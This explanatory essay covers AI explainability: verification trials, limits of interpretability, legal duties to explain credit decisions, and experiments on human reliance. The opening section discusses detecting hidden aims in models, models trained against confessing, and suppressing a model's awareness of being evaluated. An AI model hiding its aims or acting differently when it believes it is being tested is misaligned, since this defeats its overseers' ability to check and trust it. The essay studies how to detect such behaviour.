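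Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial. A developer would claim that its model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the components behind the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat this work in a sealed computing environment and publish the outcome, including any failure to reproduce the developer's results. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller experiments feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numerical settings learned in training), but not the full set of tests on the largest models.

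The trial would be useful, but it doesn't fully address the problem that motivates it, because the verifier must be able to decide the claim on a set of test cases. That is possible for "the model refuses these requests" but not for "the model has no hidden aim". Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that internal evidence could give false assurance, just as behavioural tests can. They propose looking for agreement between the three kinds of evidence. If each kind independently missed half of the true cases, all three would miss only one in eight. But if all three relied on the same examples of bad behaviour, they could all miss the same half.

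Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who make this case hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. If the tools can't detect a harmful aim, their readings are the same as if the model had none. He asks whether proving that a model has no such aim would require understanding 90 per cent of it, or 99, or 99.99. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we learn little from a failure to do so.

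Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because an imperfect check helps if its mistakes differ from those of the other checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 per cent of harmful models and an internal check misses 50 per cent. If the misses are independent, only 15 per cent of harmful models pass both, but if the internal check catches only models that the tests already catch, 30 per cent still pass. He also suggests using internal tools to improve behavioural tests, for instance by making a model think it isn't being tested. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview lists an experiment of this kind, which inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Nanda has since become more pessimistic about the field's original goal. Wiblin's introduction to a later interview with him reports that he considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability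 "probably dead".

Both sides agree that current interpretability can't support the negative claim alone. They disagree more about what internal evidence can add, which depends on whether it catches models that behavioural tests miss. The experiments with planted behaviours are discouraging because white-box tools didn't help with the models trained harder against confessing, which are more like the models that worry an overseer. A reply to Nanda's post gives a reason why real products might be different. Companies put far more effort than researchers into making a chatbot's answers sound friendly, so the answers may reveal less than the internals.

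Another reply proposes that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. A sceptic answers that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they describe. The replacement models are an early attempt at running only the understood part, but they match the original's top prediction on half of prompts, far short of 99.9 per cent. Nanda adds that the features might carry information nobody has noticed, so even a replacement that worked could contain the harmful aim.

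A researcher who found such an aim would still have to persuade other people that it exists. According to one of the replies, evidence from inside a model probably wouldn't convince others that the model was deceptive. An engineer who trusts her probe can act on what it shows, but a regulator asked to block a product would need a reason to trust the probe.

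## What a justification must contain, in principle and in law

A regulator who trusted an explanation completely would still have to judge whether the decision was allowed. Suppose the toy lender tells its refused applicant that her short time at her address lowered her score. This is true, since one year earned her only one point and three more years would have got her the loan. But she may have moved recently because she is new to the country, and the explanation does not establish whether a lender may count that against an applicant.

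To justify the refusal, the lender needs three things:

- a cause, meaning what produced the refusal;
- a standard, meaning a rule about what lenders may do;
- a ground for thinking that the refusal meets the standard.

The facts that justify a decision often lie outside the model. Suppose the standard allows a lender to use a factor only if it improves the prediction of who will repay. Two lenders use the same formula, which counts how long applicants have lived at their address. At both, 8 per cent of borrowers with less than two years at their address default, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Among borrowers with similar incomes and loans, the gap remains at one lender but disappears at the other, because recent movers there also tend to earn less and the formula already takes income into account. Both lenders would give a refused applicant the same explanation, but only the first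 could justify counting her time at her address. No explanation of the formula could reveal this difference, because it is in the repayment records.

Lawyers have long drawn a similar distinction between explanation and justification. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) write that an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows why the decision was right and just. They quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that people giving a reason for a decision usually invoke a rule broader than the decision itself. For example, if a loan officer tells an applicant "we refused you because you moved last year", the applicant can object that the bank lent to a neighbour who moved last month.

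A feature attribution commits the lender to much less. The applicant's address received an attribution of −2 relative to one reference applicant and −1 relative to another. The lender must follow the formula behind both numbers in the next case, but neither number is itself a rule.

### Whether explanations of models can do the work of legal reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues sort the purposes for which courts and officials give reasons into four groups. They argue that explanations of a model's outputs serve only one of these well when the reader is a member of the public.

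| Purpose | How reasons serve it when a person decides | Their verdict when a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| A better and fairer decision | Having to give reasons makes people slower and more careful | Fails, because a model feels no such pressure |
| Due process | The affected person learns what to challenge | Fails so far, because the explanations are hard to read and unreliable |
| Respect for human agency | Reasons treat both sides as people who act on reasons | Lost for the decision-maker, doubtful for the affected person |
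| Authority | Reasons make people readier to accept the decision | Succeeds, perhaps better than human reasons do |

They worry most about the success in the last row. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and other work in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong answers. If explanations persuade people without improving decisions or helping anyone challenge them, a right to explanation could sometimes do its holders more harm than good.

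Having to give reasons might still affect the people who design and use a model, though Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect the effect to be small. People make the important decisions: somebody at the toy lender chose to subtract three points per loan and to set the threshold at 4. A manager who knows that thousands of refusal letters will mention years at an address has a reason to check whether it predicts repayment. But the effect is certainly weaker than it is on a judge, who has to think about each case. The manager thinks about the formula once, so an applicant with unusual circumstances gets no extra care.

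The due process argument objects that explanations are hard to read and that they are unreliable. The readability objection is easier to answer. It relies largely on technical outputs such as heat maps and SHAP charts, which most people can't read, but people need no training to understand "with one open loan instead of two, we would have approved you." The reliability objection is more serious, because a lender that expects a challenge can choose which explanation to give. Even so, a partly unreliable explanation can show someone where to begin, if somebody else can check it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no alternative, and an applicant who receives no explanation is in a worse position to object.

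### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to decide how much explanation such a person should receive. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The firm hadn't refused the contract itself, but in an earlier case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can count as the decision if another company relies on it heavily.

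Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough. The firm supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK then took the city to court.

The little information she had received showed that she had very good credit, so it could hardly be a faithful account of why the firm had judged her unable to pay €10 a month.

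The Vienna court asked an expert what CK needed. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data that the firm had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that she had received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let her check all this, the firm would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With the expert's list, CK could have recomputed her own score, as anyone can at the toy lender.

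The Court of Justice started instead from the purpose of the information, which is to help people exercise their GDPR right to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The firm therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data concisely and intelligibly, however complex its system was. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard.

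Formulas can still be useful. The Court ruled that providing a complex formula alone is not enough. The toy lender's formula is one simple line of arithmetic, and with a sentence of explanation it might serve an applicant very well.

The Court also suggested that a company could adequately explain a decision by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation. The toy lender could list the changes to income, loans or years at her address that would each have been enough to change the result. But the Court let the Vienna judges decide whether this would be adequate for CK. It did not specify how many changes a company must mention or who selects them, so a company could still leave out the controversial ones.

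The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the firm's real profile of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the firm would have to explain the difference. A plausible account of some other calculation would not satisfy the Court, however easy it was to read.

It is less clear who would notice a false account. The Vienna judges feared that the right would be worthless if companies could give incorrect information, and asked whether CK must receive enough to test the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not require that. It held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. A country can't decide this in advance with a general rule favouring trade secrets, as Austria had tried to do.

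In effect, the affected person gets a short explanation and an authority can get a full one, which is a sensible way to handle the conflict between completeness and readability. But the authority gets the full version only in a dispute or an investigation, which somebody usually has to start. CK had unusually good reason to suspect a problem, because the firm's description of her contradicted its verdict. If the firm had given her a false explanation that matched the refusal, she might never have complained.

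The ruling also answers part of the case against explanations. The Court treated the explanation of a score as something a person needs in order to challenge the company, which would then have to justify what it did. The Court did not assume that explaining a score makes it fairer.

### Refusal notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the reasons to be specific, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to give the principal ones. A lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

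For automated scoring, the regulation's official commentary sets further limits on the adverse action notice:

- The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored.
- The lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

One of the commentary's examples fits the toy lender. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The applicant would learn that her address mattered, but not that three more years would have been enough. A European applicant would learn more if her lender followed the Court's suggestion.

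The US rules deliberately separate cause from justification. A car lender that scores the age of the vehicle must list that age as a reason if it contributed to the decision, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to defend the factor in the notice. The Act's ban on discrimination determines whether the lender may use the factor, and the notice is at most evidence on that question.

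The rule against omissions is the most useful part for the applicant with a missed payment and an unverified address. Each alone was enough for a refusal, so a lender would struggle to argue that either was not a principal reason. A lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, although according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders have some freedom in deciding which reasons were principal. The commentary accepts comparison with an average applicant, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. This condition makes it harder for the toy lender to keep address out of its notices through its choice of reference applicants, because comparison with an average would often put address there. But "substantially similar" has no numerical definition, and the commentary leaves lenders to choose how to measure faithfulness.

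The regulator used to be more explicit about AI. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two circulars on these notices:

| Withdrawn guidance | Its main point |
|---|---|
| Circular 2022-03 | A lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons |
| Circular 2023-03 | A lender may not pick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one |

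The 2022 circular also warned lenders that post-hoc explanations are approximations of the model, and that a lender using them must be able to check their accuracy, which might be impossible with some models.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, which still require reasons to be specific and to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A court could reach the same conclusions as the circulars from those requirements alone. But a lender that has never tested its explanation method can now more easily argue that it was not told to do so, and an applicant has lost a document she could have quoted in reply.

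### Three audiences under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope, which represents European leasing companies, notes that the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The Act's definition of an AI system, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machines that infer how to generate their outputs, so a formula that a person wrote by hand may fall outside it. To bring the toy lender within the Act, suppose a software company trained the scoring model on past loans and sold it to the lender. Under the Act, the software company is then the provider and the lender is the deployer.

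Article 13, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the lender instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The completeness requirement applies to these instructions, not to explanations of individual outputs. The provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A system without built-in explanations is not automatically in breach, as long as it is transparent enough for the lender to interpret its outputs and use them properly.

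Authorities get much more. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities what they need to assess it, as the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms;
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
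- what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters;
- the data used for training, including where it came from and how the provider selected it;
- the testing procedures, with dated and signed reports.

A feature attribution leaves out the reasons behind design choices. Annex IV doesn't mention circuits, so a company that files circuits as documentation is choosing one way to describe a system's logic. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

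Article 86, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives a person refused a loan her own right to ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure.

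Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the toy lender's software refuses people automatically, the applicant can rely on the GDPR and the ruling in CK's case. Article 86 matters more when an employee reads the score, considers the rest of the file and makes the decision. The applicant could then ask how much the score counted in the decision, which she couldn't learn from any explanation of the model.

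### Which duties apply now

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Late technical standards and missing guidance helped persuade lawmakers to delay the duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Provision | Main reader | Starting date |
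|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, documentation | Authorities | The same |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | Affected person | 2 August 2026 by its terms, but with doubtful effect until later |

The uncertainty about Article 86 comes from how the postponement works. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing from July, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all the remaining provisions, and the annotated version in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the same date. On this reading, a refused applicant can already use the right.

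Article 86 covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems, but the rule that classifies a system as high-risk has been postponed, so Article 86 may not apply until that rule does. One could argue that Article 86 doesn't need the classification rule because it refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The other provision, the amended Article 111, is harder to get around. It applies the Act to a high-risk system that entered service before the new starting date, 2 December 2027, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, Article 111 would exclude all of today's credit decisions from Article 86, and would keep excluding decisions by older models unless their design changes significantly. Under the original timetable, the two dates for these systems were the same, so there was no interval between them.

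The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but it may well delay it in effect. Lawmakers left the article's date unchanged, which is some evidence that they wanted the right to begin in August 2026. But the exclusion in Article 111 covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an applicant would be wise to base her request on the GDPR wherever she can. She may also not know there is anything to ask about, because the lender's duty to tell her that it used a high-risk system has been postponed to December 2027.

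Some overseers gained powers sooner. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, order companies to provide access to their AI systems as well as explanations of them. It can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. With access, the Office can check a company's explanation against the system itself. Its authority is limited mainly to systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and to very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not normally supervise a small lender's credit model.

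### What the legal texts require of an explanation

The requirements differ in ways that matter to someone choosing an explanation method.

| Legal text | Reader | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied to CK | Affected person | Must describe the procedure actually applied | Relevant information, but short enough to understand |
| US Regulation B | Refused applicant | Must accurately describe factors actually considered or scored | Every principal reason |
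| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Instructions must be correct | Instructions must be complete |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | Must demonstrate compliance | At least the applicable items in Annex IV |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Must be clear and meaningful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these texts prescribes a method such as SHAP or sets a minimum faithfulness score. But the GDPR and the US rules give each person a right to accurate information about her own case, so a lender that gave someone the wrong reason can't defend that reason by citing its method's average accuracy.

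Article 86 has the loosest wording on faithfulness. A vague explanation could be clear to its reader and still misdescribe what the system did, but a court would probably hold that a false explanation isn't meaningful. CK's case supports that view, since the Court interpreted "meaningful information" as information about what the company actually did.

Only the technical documentation has to contain all three parts of a justification: an account of how the system works, a set of legal requirements, and evidence that the system meets them. But it justifies putting the system into use, not refusing a particular person. A model could pass every test in its documentation and still refuse the applicant because a duplicate record caused her one loan to be counted twice. The documentation wouldn't show this error, but she would spot it at once if an explanation mentioned two open loans.

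But she can't answer her question about the address from her own file. The lender or the software company holds any evidence that years at an address predict repayment, and the AI Act gives her no right to read the documentation. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can request it through the authority that supervises AI systems. She could take her complaint to such a body once the documentation duty applies to the lender's model, but she would first have to know that her address had counted against her.

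## How different readers understand the same explanation

Suppose the toy lender does tell people about the address. It calculates one feature attribution for the refused applicant and sends the same line to the engineer who maintains the software, to an official investigating her complaint, and to the applicant herself:

income −4, open loans +3, address −2

The shares are exact. They compare her with the earlier reference applicant, who earns €5,000 a month and has three open loans, but the lender did not mention that applicant in the line.

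The applicant's share for loans is positive only because the reference applicant has one more loan than she does. She could easily conclude that her loans helped her and that another would help more, but a third loan would lower her score from 1 to −2. The official might infer that this lender doesn't penalize people for having loans, and not check further. The engineer would probably ask which reference the software had used before interpreting the signs.

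| Reader | What the reader does with the line | What the reader must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Checks the records and reruns the formula | Which reference the software used, and where it approximates |
| Official | Decides whether the refusal was permitted | That another reference could reorder the reasons, how often the lender's explanations are wrong, and what the law allows |
| Applicant | Decides what to change before reapplying | That a share is not advice, and which changes would be enough |

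### Readers who know the method

Even training in machine learning often doesn't supply the engineer's knowledge. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two explanation tools, one of them SHAP. The data scientists over-trusted and misused both, according to a summary in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018).

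*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where the same complaint came up. The 33 participants came from five countries and included 15 model developers, nine policymakers and six legal experts. One participant said that data scientists had heard of explanation methods but were "clueless about how to use" them.

In one experiment, 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no knowledge of programming or AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its moves, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, so they showed which move it rated highest but not why.

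Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons best overall. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements but rated the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent. Many of them thought the numbers would be useful for debugging. The people without AI knowledge preferred the announcements to the numbers on every question except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

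The experiment suggests that technical training can replace one kind of unfounded trust with another. The participants were students ranking cartoon robots, so it doesn't measure how often working engineers make bad decisions.

### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

A person who works with a model's recommendations can rely on it too much or too little. Each mistake has its own rate:

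over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse loans, and 900 are right. Whenever she rejects a recommendation, she does the opposite, so rejecting a wrong one produces a right decision.

| How the officer works | Right ones rejected (of 900) | Wrong ones accepted (of 100) | Right decisions |
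|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90 | 50 | 860 |
| With explanations that make her more accepting | 60 | 80 | 860 |
| With very persuasive explanations | 20 | 80 | 900 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 100 | 900 |

In the second row, the explanations have led her to accept 30 more right recommendations and 30 more wrong ones, so her accuracy hasn't changed. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found something similar in their experiments, as Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) recount in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. People accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but they were no more accurate.

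The third row shows that higher accuracy in such experiments can hide a drop in the number of errors caught. The reviewer's accuracy has risen by four percentage points, which would look like a success in a published result, yet she now catches only 20 of the 100 errors instead of 50. This might satisfy a company that only wants more right decisions, but a regulator that required a human reviewer in order to catch the model's errors now gets fewer than half as many caught, and could have had the same accuracy with no reviewer.

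Under-reliance is easier to overlook because a reviewer who overrules a model looks conscientious. When the officer had no explanations, she rejected 90 correct recommendations. Each rejection was an error she introduced, and some of the people affected would have received a loan if she had accepted the model's recommendation.

### A clear model and a flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both errors in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, and published the final version in 2021. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of flats in New York. One group had no model to help them. The other groups used a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either the weight the model gave each input or only its predictions.

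Every model predicted the same prices for all but one test flat, so any differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were much better at guessing what it would predict. They also rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Asking readers how much an explanation reassured them is therefore a poor way to predict how they will use it.

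The researchers invented the last flat to make the model misprice it. The flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (about 67 square metres). The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overvalued the flat at $1.5 million. People who could see the model's weights had the information to spot the mistake, yet on average their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-input model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

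Here, a completely faithful and very simple explanation increased over-reliance. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices, although another unusual flat in the first experiment had shown no such difference. Later experiments suggest two remedies. When people gave their own price before seeing the model's, or when a message pointed out that the flat was unusual, the researchers no longer found that visible weights made the error harder to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights had overloaded people with detail, so they didn't notice the bathrooms.

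Too much detail may also cause under-reliance. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights followed the model less closely on ordinary flats, and their own estimates were less accurate. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a professional valuer would surely notice three bathrooms. But an official reviewing her two-hundredth loan file of the week may be in a similar position to the participants. She would probably do better if she judged each file before seeing the recommendation and had software that flagged the unusual ones.

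### Seeing discrimination and preventing it

The largest experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

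About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The explanations were a simplified form of LIME's output that marked each characteristic with plus or minus signs, as in "Male + +" and "Female − −". The researchers also told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

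The discrimination affected professionals' choices even though it was shown on the screen next to a warning. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also biased choices against Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The professionals often went against both models' advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so they were rejecting many useful recommendations. They also absorbed some of the generic model's bias, which shows that the same group can rely on advice both too little and too much.

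Everyone who had a model also had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or did harm, but it does show that this explanation and the warning together were not enough. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that they lacked guidance and authority rather than knowledge of the model. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, and asked when they should overrule a recommendation. The pay in the experiment may also have encouraged them to put the employer's interests first, since it rewarded picking whoever would perform best. A reader who can see that a model penalises women still needs a rule that forbids it and the authority to act on that rule.

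Drawing attention to a sensitive factor can also make people reject more recommendations without making them better at choosing which to reject. ScienceBlog reports a study by De-Arteaga in which people overruled a model 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant factors. The extra rejections were no more accurate, and neither type of explanation improved accuracy compared with no explanation. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) simulated hiring decisions with biased recommendations and found that people who received counterfactual explanations reversed the model's bias, which would seem unfair to applicants from the group the model had favoured.

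In November 2026, Daish and colleagues reported an experiment in which 48 members of the public decided whether to grant parole, using profiles based on real criminal records in Florida. The researchers had copied each record across races and sexes so that no group looked worse than another. Each participant made decisions under three conditions: alone, with recommendations from an AI system, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the system was supposed to be. Decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity when participants had the charts than when they decided alone.

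However, the charts were randomly generated and contained no information about any model, so whatever good they did must have come from prompting people to think about bias. The recommendations were also deliberately balanced, which could have made decisions fairer by itself, and adding the charts to them improved fairness only marginally. A reminder to be careful may well be useful to parole officers. But if they mistook the charts for measurements, they would trust some biased systems and distrust some sound ones.

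Results like these have reached regulators. In a paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. One of the assumptions it examines is that explainable AI improves human oversight.

### When a simpler explanation is still true

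Shortening a full explanation can keep it from overwhelming people, and the law requires explanations to be concise and intelligible, but a short explanation can still mislead. The toy lender might begin by putting its shares into words: "Your income was the main reason for our decision. Your loans counted in your favour." This is easier to read than the numbers, but it is just as likely to lead the applicant to seek a third loan, because it still leaves out the reference.

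Shortening the explanation to "your income was too low" makes it less faithful, because the same income would have been enough with one fewer loan. The counterfactual is about as short and avoids this problem: "With one open loan instead of two, we would have approved you." It is incomplete, but the applicant can act on it without knowing what the lender left out. Shortening a statement makes it less faithful when what remains depends on the missing details, and the lender can often avoid this by choosing a different statement.

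Sometimes the model itself makes a simple explanation untrue. In the earlier lending example, an applicant's score dips by a point when monthly income rises from €3,000 to €3,500, then climbs again, so the lender can't truthfully say that earning more will help. It could name an income that would be enough, but an applicant who got only partway there might end up with a lower score than before. A true explanation has to include the dip unless the lender removes it from the model.

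Simplifying a whole model introduces errors that anyone with access to the model can measure. A common approach is to train a small decision tree to imitate the model, then show readers the tree. If the tree and the model agree on 95 per cent of applications, an official can get a fair idea of the lender's policy from the tree. But if the lender used the tree to explain 10,000 individual decisions, about 500 applicants would receive an explanation of a decision the model hadn't made. The lender should at least give the official the 95 per cent figure along with the tree.

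Participants in the 2020 workshop preferred to let readers choose how much detail they get. In their example, a doctor explains a model's prediction to a patient in conversation, and brings up the rate of false alarms or the importance of each factor only if the patient asks. Giving less detail needn't make the explanation less faithful, provided that the short version remains true when the patient hears the long one. "Your income was too low" doesn't meet this condition, because an applicant who sees the formula can tell that it isn't true.

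### What one lender gave its lawyers

*On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) describes a case in which explanations for people outside the development team seem to have worked. A US consumer lender wanted to use a model to approve or refuse credit, but first it had to satisfy its compliance and legal teams. None of their members had a degree in science or mathematics, and all but two had law degrees. They could all draw a bell curve and explain roughly what a standard deviation measures, but they would have needed a lot of teaching to understand SHAP charts.

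The machine learning team began by asking what the lawyers would use an explanation for. Compliance wanted evidence that the model did not discriminate against protected groups, and the legal team wanted to know whether it covered every situation the law required. The engineers then gave them:

- a comparison of approval rates between groups;
- a list of the model's inputs and their overall importance;
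- simplified versions of technical explanations, including LIME and Shapley values;
- individual cases, some chosen at random and some in which a human reviewer had reversed a decision.

The comparison between groups rests on one division:

impact ratio = group's approval rate ÷ baseline group's approval rate

| Group | Applications | Approved | Approval rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
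| Baseline | 1,246,841 | 89,218 | 7.2% | 1.00 |
| Group 1 | 1,495,032 | 93,071 | 6.2% | 0.87 |
| Group 2 | 288,583 | 23,954 | 8.3% | 1.16 |

A lawyer can read this table without knowing how the model works. The table doesn't describe the model's internals, so it can't misrepresent them. Its weakness is that the team had to infer each applicant's group from outside sources, because lenders may not collect data on race or gender for such decisions. The ratios are only as accurate as those inferences.

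The table also can't show why Group 1 did worse. When the lawyers objected to a ratio or an input, the engineers went back to their own tools. They might find an odd branch in a decision tree that approximated the model, then use SHAP on the people that branch affected. They repaired the model, tested it, and sent the lawyers a new set of simplified documents. The lawyers' judgements led to changes in the model, which rarely happens when a reader can only accept or reject an explanation.

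The compliance and legal teams also shared their knowledge. They pointed out that using marital status or a doctorate as an input, which a published machine learning paper had treated as widespread practice, would break the industry's rules. An engineer reading a feature attribution might have thought both inputs sensible.

The case is limited evidence. One of the people who wrote it up had spent eight months at the lender as an intern, the work was judged a success because the model went into use, and nobody compared these documents with a different set. The lawyers also worked for the lender, so they could ask the engineers for more information. A regulator can do so only with legal powers, and an applicant can hardly do so at all. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, describes a similar role for explanations in the work of companies' internal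 auditors, but says that auditors also need documentation, user feedback and an understanding of how the company monitors its models.

### What applicants do with an explanation

There is much less evidence about affected people, and some of it concerns what they like rather than what they understand. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites a text-classification experiment in which explanations of the facts behind an output suited people when they had expected that output. When they hadn't, neither those explanations nor counterfactual ones seemed appropriate. People who are refused a loan usually hoped to be approved, so they may be the hardest readers for lenders to satisfy.

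Participants in the workshop discussed software that screens applications to rent a flat. They expected brokers and experienced applicants to learn from its explanations how to write better applications while disadvantaged applicants kept being rejected, so the same accurate explanation could widen the gap between them. One participant suggested using simpler models whose explanations people can act on. For readers with little expertise, participants thought counterfactual explanations about important factors would be the most useful. These were the opinions of invited experts. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues argue that learning how such groups respond would require designing and testing systems with them.

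Even a reader who understands an explanation can make the model's prediction less accurate by acting on it. In another example from the workshop, a doctor tells a patient that a model attributes much of her health risk to her weight. She loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which the model doesn't measure, so it now underestimates her risk. Similarly, the toy lender's applicant could read "one open loan instead of two" correctly and pay off one of her loans with money borrowed from her brother. The lender would approve her, although she would owe as much as before.

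## Whether one method can serve every purpose

The simplest proposal for serving the engineer, the official and the applicant is to use only models that people can read. The toy lender is a good test of this proposal because anyone can read its formula, yet each of them needed something different from it.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black box models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm to society. She recommends building readable models from the start and describes possible uses for them in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable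 model.

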